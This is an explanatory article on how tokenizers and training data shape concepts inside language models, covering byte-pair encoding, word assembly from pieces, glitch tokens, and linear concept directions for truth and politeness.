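# How Concepts in Language Models Depend on Tokens and Training Data

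## What a concept inside a language model is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely every possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that step, one piece at a time. The model's developers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, rather than writing in grammar rules or facts about geography. They run trillions of words of web pages, books and code through the program and keep adjusting the weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next.

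Researchers find patterns of numbers inside trained models that track recognisable things, such as whether a sentence is true, how polite a request is, or which month a text mentions. They call these things concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances or contexts. This definition allows for concepts that no human language has a word for.

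A language model's concepts are connected to the things they represent only indirectly, because the model reads and writes only pieces of text from a fixed list and learns only from regularities in its training text. How much each of these constraints shapes the concepts is an empirical question, and answering it requires some technical tools.

### From a sentence to the next token

Before a language model processes an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Paris is in", a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Common words like these are usually one token each. Rarer words are often split into several, and the splits don't necessarily follow spelling or grammar. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, attributes the error to the model receiving the word as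 chunks rather than as individual letters. After splitting the text, the tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, the list of all the model's tokens, which typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries.

These numbers don't reflect what the tokens mean. If "cat" is token 5847 and "dog" is token 8392, nothing about the numbers shows that both are animals. So the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) that training has adjusted. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar embeddings. But each token has only one embedding, so "bank" starts out with the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about deposits.

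The difference appears in the layers, a stack of processing steps that numbers from a dozen to more than a hundred. The vector inside the model at one layer and one token position is an activation. Each layer leaves the old activation in place and adds to it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other positions, so the activation at "bank" can include information from "river". The feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. In the Paris sentence, these additions can put information about Paris into the activation at the last word, "in".

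After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of that final activation with each unembedding, a learned vector for one of the tokens it could write. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If vectors had only two entries and the final activation were (2, 1), an unembedding of (1.5, 1) for "France" would score 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. With (0.5, 1), "Canada" would score 2, and with (−1, 0), "banana" would score −2. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their total. This gives "France" 88%, "Canada" 12% and "banana" 0.2% if these three were the whole vocabulary.

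### How byte-pair encoding builds the vocabulary

Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on other words. To handle those words, the method starts from single characters, counts all adjacent pairs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats for a chosen number of merges, which is its only setting.

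Their toy text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a marker at the end of each word. The letters *e* and *s* are adjacent in "newest" and "widest", so the pair occurs nine times, and no pair is more frequent. When pairs tie, the program takes the one it counted first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
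| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end of word | 9 | est (word-final) |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

After five merges, the tokenizer can split "lowest", a word absent from the text, into "low" and "est". A grammarian would split it the same way, but the procedure counted only frequency, and different counts would have produced a different split. The vocabulary depends on the text it was built from, so tokens and data are not wholly separate influences. For example, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o reveal a non-trivial amount of Chinese in the text that produced it.

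Developers normally settle the list of tokens before training and then keep it. They can change it later, but this takes extra work because the rest of the network has learned to use each token's embedding and unembedding, and a new token has neither. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that careless starting values for the new vectors can significantly degrade a model, and proposes building them from the vectors of tokens that both vocabularies share. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) trained only the new vectors on 600 billion tokens of text, which recovered most of the lost performance, but then had to train the full model to close the remaining gap.

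### Concepts as directions

An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is, informally, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in that space: move an activation one way and the text it stands for becomes more polite, or more feminine, or more true. The best-known illustration is older than today's models. In early word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". (A stricter definition of a concept, built on such word pairs, ties it to the output vocabulary.)

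It is still unclear how far this idea holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, some models represent the days of the week in a circle. The problem with the weak version is that no counterexample could refute it. Even the success of word arithmetic depends on the test. With a set of word vectors called GloVe, it solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction is definite only if it specifies a model, a place inside it, a feature and a dataset. That seems right, and it applies to every "truth direction" in the literature.

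The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran simple true and false statements through models of Meta's LLaMA-2 family, for example of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and subtracted the average activation of the false ones from the average of the true ones. With invented activations of two numbers each:

- true statements: (3, 1), (5, 2), (4, 3), with mean (4, 2)
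- false statements: (1, 2), (2, 0), (0, 1), with mean (1, 1)
- concept direction: (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1)

The dot product of an activation with (3, 1) serves as a truth score. The true statements score 10, 17 and 15, and the false ones score 5, 6 and 1. A cut-off at 9, halfway between the two groups' mean scores, sorts all six correctly.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. The usual kind also has a direction and a score, but its direction is the one that best separates the labelled examples, which may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. Suppose truth pushes activations along (1, 0), while sentence length,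 which varies independently of truth, pushes them along (1, 1). The difference of means is then (1, 0). The ideal probe uses (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels length and leaves only truth. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would raise truth by two units and lower length by one.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The six statements above form nine true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a false statement that scores 12, it ranks above the true statement that scores 10, so eleven of the twelve pairs are in the right order and the AUROC drops to 0.92. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

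Steering means adding a concept direction to the model's activations while it is writing. In the toy example, adding (3, 1) to the false statement at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3), where one of the true statements lies. In a real model, researchers test whether the output changes accordingly.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to name the concept beforehand and collect examples of it. It is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. People or other models then label an item by looking at the texts in which it is active. One item in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation made the model write more about the bridge.

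*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these tools on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each steering score, from 0 to 2, combined another language model's ratings of how well the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
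| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe matches the difference of means at detecting concepts but steers less than half as well, as one would expect if it had learned a filter. The autoencoder's weak detection is largely due to poor labels. When Wu and colleagues chose its dictionary items by testing them on labelled examples, its AUROC rose to 0.917. A classifier that only counts the words in the text, using nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to quirks of their machine-written test data, but a high AUROC alone still doesn't show that a method has detected an abstract concept rather than a set of telltale words.

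*Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the same point about grammar, warning that a probe for grammatical category may really be detecting which word is present. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe can also read information that the model does not use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. In those cases, the activations contained the correct answer, but the later computation did not use it.

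Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information in its activations. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true or false. They then reran it many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Replacements at the city name, around the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt shifted the answer towards "TRUE", so the model was using the information in those activations. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention may disturb several features at once. They add that if removing a piece of information has no effect, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, since the model may hold a copy elsewhere.

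### Truth and politeness

Marks and Tegmark restrict truth to factuality, the truth or falsehood of a factual statement. Whether Chicago is in Canada depends on where Chicago is, and no change in how people talk about the city would move it. Truth in this sense is a match between a statement and the world. (Probes for it do fail on some kinds of statement.)

Politeness, by contrast, is defined only by the habits of speakers. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) describes polite output as aligning with expected social norms and etiquette. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) rates requests from −2 to +2 by how polite they would sound to a typical recipient, whatever the writer intended. Thanks, apologies and hedges such as "could you" raise the score. The token "please" raises it in the middle of a sentence but lowers it at the start, where it can sound like a command.

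Researchers study both concepts the same way. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) built a politeness direction from 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences, again by difference of means. Researchers can check the labels for the other concept in an atlas, but only people can judge whether a sentence is polite.

### Comparing with people, and the possible sources of a concept

Such concepts can be compared with human ones by their stability and breadth. Stability is whether a concept stays the same across wording, context and time. A truth direction is stable if it gives similar scores to "Paris is in France" and "France is the country where Paris lies", and if those scores change little between a geography quiz and the middle of a novel. Breadth is how much a concept covers and how well it extends to new cases, such as whether a direction found on statements about cities also separates true from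 false statements about arithmetic. A concept can have one property without the other. For example, a direction that handled every phrasing of a claim about cities and nothing else would be stable but narrow.

Tokens and training data could each limit both. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that a text-trained model has access only to sequences of tokens and the patterns among them, and that splitting text badly into tokens obscures those patterns and gives the model poor building blocks for meaning. A concept learned from which words appear together may also reflect accidents of the training data, such as which facts people often write down or whose manners are most common on the web.

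Concepts may instead mirror the world, so that any sufficiently capable model would learn much the same ones regardless of its tokens and training data. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the claim that separately trained models develop similar computations. They find weaker support for the claim that the models' internal representations converge, and recent tests suggest that this support is fragile.

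The three possibilities lead to different predictions. If concepts depend on tokens, retraining a model on the same text with a different tokenizer should change them. If they depend on the data, changing the text but keeping the tokenizer should change them. If they mirror the world, neither change should have much effect, as long as the text still contains enough information about the world. The distinction is less clear for politeness, because politeness is itself a set of habits, and a model learns about those habits only from its training text.

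## How word pieces are assembled into word meanings

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means north or east. Capitalization also changes the split. "Hawaii" becomes *Hawai* and *i*, but "hawaii" becomes *ha*, *w*, *ai* and *i*. Llama 2 still handles most such words well. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) give these examples in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They argue that a model must store the meanings of such combinations somewhere, because the meaning of "patrolling" can't be derived from *pat* and *rolling*.

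Researchers call the process that turns pieces into words detokenization. If "northeastern" is split into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, the activation at *astern* starts as the embedding of that piece alone. In the early layers, attention adds information from the other three pieces. The feed-forward networks then turn this mixture into something close to a vector for "northeastern", which later layers use much as they would use the vector for a one-token word. The meaning collects at the last piece because attention only carries information forwards through the text, so the activation at *n* can't reflect the pieces that follow it. Likewise, "Space" could be followed by "Needle" or "Jam", so a model can't bring in facts about Seattle until it has processed "Needle".

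### Words without a token of their own

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 represents words that are missing from its vocabulary. They ran 10,000 English words of two to four tokens through the model, along with nonwords made by shuffling the tokens while keeping endings such as *ing* at the end. A probe that classified each activation by its nearest neighbours distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the second-to-last. If the probe had only detected familiar sequences, it should have done well at the second-to-last token too, because the inner tokens of a word also often occur together.

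They then tested whether the activation at a word's last piece identifies that particular word. They inserted this activation, in place of an embedding, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat "this word" twice. The model had never received such a vector as an input in training, but with activations from layers 5 to 7, it still wrote out all the pieces of the original word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, an activation from at least one layer worked.

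Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of word representations that goes beyond its list of tokens. The remaining 22.6% of words may be missing from it, though the repetition prompt may have failed to retrieve some of them. The representations can serve as new vocabulary entries. After a short training run that adjusted only the new entries, the model predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 51.9% of the time, against 52.2% with its original vocabulary. When the new entries started from the average of the pieces' vectors instead, accuracy was 47.3%, so a word's representation contains information that this average lacks.

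Kaplan and colleagues tested what the feed-forward networks contribute by splitting one-token words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing*. For 85% of these words, the activation at the last piece came to match the embedding of the whole word. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers, the figure fell to 18%. Part of that drop is expected, because they chose which outputs to delete by their resemblance to the whole word.

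The test of the model's behaviour is more convincing. When country names were split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time. Deleting random feed-forward outputs reduced this to 74%, while deleting the ones that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%. A model that fails to assemble a country's name therefore loses facts about that country, which it needs to tell true statements about it from false ones.

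### Attention first, then the feed-forward network

A more recent study, *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), locates these steps precisely. It also split one-token words in two, and compared the activation at the last piece with that of the unsplit word near the end of the network. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some splits scored much higher than others. *Po* + *or* reached 0.91 with "poor", but *err* + *or* reached only 0.48 with "error".

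Splits with higher similarity were more likely to give the same next-token prediction as the unsplit word. The model's top prediction matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. After *advance* + *d*, for example, Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* had started "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that end in the same piece to separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward network. "Poor" and "error" both end in *or* here, so any difference at *or* must come from the earlier piece. They copied the output of a single attention step at *or* from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the final activation moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the output of the second layer's attention step closed 53% of the gap between the two runs on average, more than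 any other single component. The same replacement closed only 6% in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

For pairs that share their first piece, such as *fo* + *lder* and *fo* + *od*, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

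Words split into more pieces need a few more layers to assemble. Two-piece words were largely complete after the third of 32 layers and six-piece words after the seventh, with the middle pieces passing information to the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers needed depended on how a model encodes word order. Models that encode the distance between tokens needed one to five layers, and models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Neither the tokenizer nor the training corpus explained the difference.

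The study's main limitation is that it covers only words with their own token, because its method compares the split version of a word with the unsplit one. This excludes "Northeastern" and most rare words and names, which depend on detokenization the most.

It is also unclear whether the feed-forward network looks up a stored word or computes one. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the network's output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, and they take this smoothness as evidence against a lookup. But adding half of a looked-up vector would also move the activation part of the way, so a smooth rise is consistent with both explanations. The two positions are fairly similar anyway, because Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word.

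The store also seems to contain parts of words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the repetition test to every piece of a word, not just the last. Their model receives "Layla" as *L*, *ay* and *la*. They could read out "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer, and the full name at the third piece in the fifth layer. They saw this step-by-step assembly in several languages, including English and Gujarati. It matters more for some languages than for others because the tokenizer splits them into more pieces. The model they studied, Alibaba's Qwen3, needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same text in English.

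### Losing the spelling and copying it anyway

As a model combines the pieces of a word, information about those pieces fades. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from the activations of Llama 2 and Llama 3. At most positions, the probes could identify the current token and the one before it well into the network. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. The name is slightly too strong, because a linear probe may miss information that the model holds in another form, and because accuracy did not drop in the same way at the word's earlier tokens.

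They also tried to list the inner lexicon by searching 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences whose token information is erased. For Llama 2, the search returned about 1,800 sequences, of which 45% were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, it returned fewer single words and more long phrases, such as "thank you for your understanding". This hints that the inner lexicon holds words and phrases that don't have their own token, but the method misses too many words to establish this.

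If the last piece loses the spelling, a model needs some other way to copy a word exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models copy meanings and spellings with different attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer and have separate weights. To find the heads that copy whole words, they gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the random tokens. A head that carries the whole name should raise the probability of the name's second token before the model has written the first. They tested each head by inserting its output into a run without the repetition. To find the heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the name with more random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

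The two searches turned up largely different heads. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane", which it receives as *window*, *p* and *ane*, the token heads draw mostly on *window* and the concept heads on *ane*, where the meaning of the whole word has collected. Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group while the model copied or translated lists of ten words:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
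|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Either route can copy English words, so the model can still copy them when one is disabled. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 2 began to paraphrase text it was supposed to repeat. For instance, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" as "parrot". The split between the routes was less clear in Pythia, an older model, and for single-token words.

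The concept heads and token heads can also be used to separate meaning from spelling within one activation. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried word arithmetic, such as "king" − "man" + "woman" = "queen", on Llama 2's activations. Accuracy on country–capital analogies with raw activations was at most about 50%. A transformation built from the concept heads' weights raised it to about the level they got by asking the model directly. For word-form analogies such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", a transformation built from the token heads raised accuracy from around 30% to around 80%. Meaning and spelling therefore occupy partly separate directions in the activations, and a model can use either.

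### What the pieces still contribute

If detokenization always worked perfectly, the choice of pieces would not matter. Whether the pieces still affect a word's meaning depends first on whether they contain any information about that meaning. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, compared pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which share the GPT-4 token *bat*. They tested 41 languages with the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The controls were pairs that share a random chunk of similar length, such as "baton" and "glutton", and pairs drawn at random, such as "baton" and "dog".

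Judged by one set of word vectors, word pairs that shared a token were on average 8% more similar in meaning than pairs that shared a random chunk, and 57% more similar than random pairs. The advantage over chunks is modest, but it remained for words with no common root or ending. Tokens can therefore carry meaning even when they are not units of grammar, as *enc* does in linking "encodings" to "encodified". In most languages that use neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic alphabet, the GPT-4 tokenizer did no better than random chunks, but GPT-4o's did better in most of these languages.

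A token can contain information about meaning without a model using it. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models use this information, mainly with Chinese characters.

Most Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the radical for grass. Models receive the bytes that computers use to store characters, normally three per character, rather than the characters' shapes. The tokenizer may turn these bytes into one, two or three tokens. Because the storage standard orders characters by radical, characters that begin with the same token usually share a radical.

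Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 whether pairs of Chinese characters share a radical, including pairs that share a first token but not a radical, or the reverse. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the character for "camel" shares its first token with "tailbone", which has a different radical, but not with "extra horse", which has the same radical. A shared first token raised the probability of a "yes" by 22 percentage points in GPT-4, 43 in Llama 3 and 54 in GPT-4o, after accounting for whether the radicals matched. GPT-4o and Llama 3 said "yes" more often to pairs that share only a first token, like "camel" and "tailbone", than to pairs that share only a radical, like "camel" and "extra horse".

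A question about radicals may lead a model to rely on spelling, so Haslett also asked the models to rate similarity in meaning from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals. A shared first token still raised the ratings by a quarter to three quarters of a point, depending on the model.

In an experiment covering twelve European languages, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were shown sets of five words and asked which word was unlike the others. Four of the words ended in the same suffix and the same token, such as the French "portons", "sortons", "perdons" and "nichons", which end in the token *ons*. The fifth, "entrons", has the same suffix, but GPT-4's tokenizer splits it so that the last token is *rons*. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd token 34% of the time and Llama 3 picked it 26% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The effect was significant in English for all three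 models but not in every language. It was also much weaker than that of a real difference in suffix, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected over 90% of the time.

These results are compatible with detokenization. Haslett presented words and characters without surrounding text, and the odd-one-out question didn't specify whether to go by meaning or form. The similarity ratings are harder to explain this way. The effect on judgements about radicals was largest in GPT-4o and Llama 3. Their larger vocabularies give common characters a single token, so their test sets contained rarer characters, which Haslett thinks explains the larger effect. The most likely interpretation is that pieces matter most for words that are rare in a model's training data and have to be interpreted from their parts. All three models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

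### Tokens without a concept

The inner lexicon contains words that have no token of their own, but a vocabulary can also contain tokens for which the model has learned no usable meaning. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause visible errors. They arise when a string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but hardly occurs in the text used to train the model, for example because the developers filtered out a website after building the tokenizer. Training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token appears, so an under-trained token's embedding stays close to its random starting values.

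Byte-pair encoding can produce such tokens even when both texts are the same. In the toy example with "newest" and "widest", the first merge created *es* and the second merged every *es* into *est*. The token *es* stays in the vocabulary but no longer appears in the split text. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from Qwen3.8-27B, where *rastructure* is an intermediate step in building the token "Infrastructure" and fails the paper's tests when it stands alone.

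In tests of the full vocabularies of ten models, between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens counted as glitches. These rates are high because the definition is broad. A token qualifies if the model fails any one of three tasks, which are repeating it, spelling it and counting its characters. For about 22% of the flagged tokens, the model failed only the counting task, and a model can miscount the letters of a word whose meaning it represents well, as with "strawberry". Failing to repeat a token is closer to having no concept for it, but models failed to repeat only 55% of the flagged tokens, or 7% to 10% of each vocabulary. Even these probably include fragments, such as parts of a character, that were never going to have a meaning.

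A model can know about a string even when its token for that string is faulty. When Tang and colleagues asked a model about "fortawesome", a single glitch token, it described a game about building forts. When they asked about "fort awesome", with a space and ordinary tokens, it described a library of icons. Their repair replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the text or the model. With this repair, 85% of the flagged tokens passed all three tests, and the model also gave the relevant answer about "fortawesome". In such cases, the model can assemble the word from well-trained pieces, and only the single token lacks a working link to it. The repair is not possible for 5% of the flagged tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single bytes and other very short units, because no other tokens spell the same string.

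## How the output vocabulary limits which concepts can be defined and named

A model can represent "northeastern" without having a token for it, but it can only write in tokens. An influential formal definition of a concept is based on how the model scores each possible next token, so it covers only concepts that show up in the choice between single tokens.

### Concepts as differences between tokens

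The softmax step from the Paris example has this general form:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

Here x is the text so far, λ(x) is the final activation, γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, treat a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a text is about a man or a woman. They specify it by pairs of tokens that differ only in this respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The concept has a direction d if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of d:

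γ("queen") − γ("king") = α d, with α > 0

This ties word arithmetic to what the model writes. When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sums in the softmax formula cancel, which leaves

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x) · d

The same direction d therefore measures how strongly a text favours the female word in every pair, although α may vary between pairs.

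### How the token list enters the geometry

Steering a model by adding d to the final activation can change other concepts too. Training also doesn't determine the angles between directions. If we stretched all the unembeddings along one axis and shrank the final activations along it by the same factor, every probability would stay the same, but the angles would change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

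Park and colleagues settle the angles with an extra requirement. Concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be at right angles. They call a generalised dot product with this property a causal inner product, and estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which records how much they vary along each axis and how their coordinates vary together. The estimate assumes that knowing a random token from the vocabulary is French barely helps us predict whether it is male or female.

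Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), and their French equivalents "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). The gender difference is (2, 0) and the language difference is (1, 1). The covariance matrix has the rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the gender difference by this inverse gives the steering vector for gender.

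| Method | Angle between gender and language | Steering vector for gender | Change in "queen" over "king" | Change in "roi" over "king" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 45° | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 |
| Causal, all four tokens | 90° | (2, −2) | +4 | 0 |
| Causal, no token for "reine" | 60° | (3, 0) | +6 | +3 |

With all four tokens, the causal inner product gives a vector that changes gender without changing the language. If the vocabulary had no token for "reine", the calculation would go wrong even if the other three vectors stayed the same, because the covariance would be different. The geometry depends on the whole vocabulary, although one missing word hardly matters among tens of thousands. Each token also counts once, so "the" has no more influence than a fragment that almost never occurs in text.

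Park and colleagues tested the definition on Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, using 27 concepts such as male–female, singular–plural and English–French. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors over all pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". When they added the gender vector to the activation after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. Over a set of similar prompts, adding the vector barely changed the odds of "King" over "king".

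The vocabulary restricted even this test. Llama 2 splits "princess" into *prin* and *cess*, so the word has no unembedding and can't be part of a pair. The male–female concept was left with eleven pairs. A token can also appear in several words, as with the French "est" ("east"), which is also a piece of "estuary", and this adds noise to its vector.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence about angles, arguing that this kind of orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. It also finds such orthogonality where the theory gives no reason to expect it. The objection applies less to the steering results, because a random direction would be unlikely to turn "king" into "queen".

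### Truth has no pair of tokens

The difference between the tokens "king" and "queen" can represent gender, but no pair of tokens can represent truth in the same way. Replacing "flat" with "round" makes "The Earth is flat" true but "A football pitch is flat" false, so the difference between the two tokens would have to point towards truth in one sentence and away from it in the other. The difference between "true" and "false" is of little help because it measures how likely the model is to write one label rather than the other, and a model can generate "Chicago is in Canada" without writing either. Politeness has a similar problem, because the effect of "please" depends on its place in the sentence.

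*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word names an animal. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that this still equates the concept with a set of tokens, such as "predator", "bird" and "dog". Xiong instead describes a concept by its attributes, with a direction for each attribute. A bird, for example, is something that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs.

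Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, define a concept as a direction, without using token pairs. Besides the problem with truth, they point out that a token pair can be ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead estimate the direction from pairs of prompts, for example a truthful and an untruthful one. They subtract the activations within each pair, scale every difference to length 1 and add up the results.

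This is close to the difference of means, except that each pair has equal weight. For example, differences of (3, 4) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 5). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.6, 1.8), a vector closer in direction to the second difference. The sum is the best estimate if the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is symmetric around the true direction. One version of the method measures length in the ordinary way and doesn't involve the vocabulary. Another measures it using the covariance of the vocabulary's vectors, as Park and colleagues did.

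Truth can have a direction under Nguyen and Leng's definition, which accepts any direction as a concept. This is weaker than the definition of Park and colleagues, who require a steering direction to leave independent concepts unchanged. If the untruthful prompts also happen to be longer, Nguyen and Leng's direction will partly represent length. The choice of examples, rather than the vocabulary, now limits which concepts can be defined.

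### Reading out concepts that have no token

A concept without its own token is also harder to find inside a model. Researchers often interpret an activation by ranking the tokens it favours. The J-lens does this by estimating how a change in the activation would affect the model's later output on average. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 a sentence asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first identify the object as a "black hole". The J-lens could only show "black", which might equally belong to "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" has the same sum.

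Gong and colleagues use the model to build a vector for the whole phrase. They insert the phrase into a prompt with an instruction to remember a concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. To get the vector, they take the model's activations over the statement about Paris and subtract their usual values.

To check these vectors, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, for example *air* + *port*. They then compared each split word's vector with the J-lens directions of the 500 original words and picked the closest. This was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Using the direction of the first piece, or the average of the two pieces' directions, found the right word in at most 66.8% of cases. A model can therefore arrive at the direction for "airport" without receiving that token,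 which fits the evidence on detokenization.

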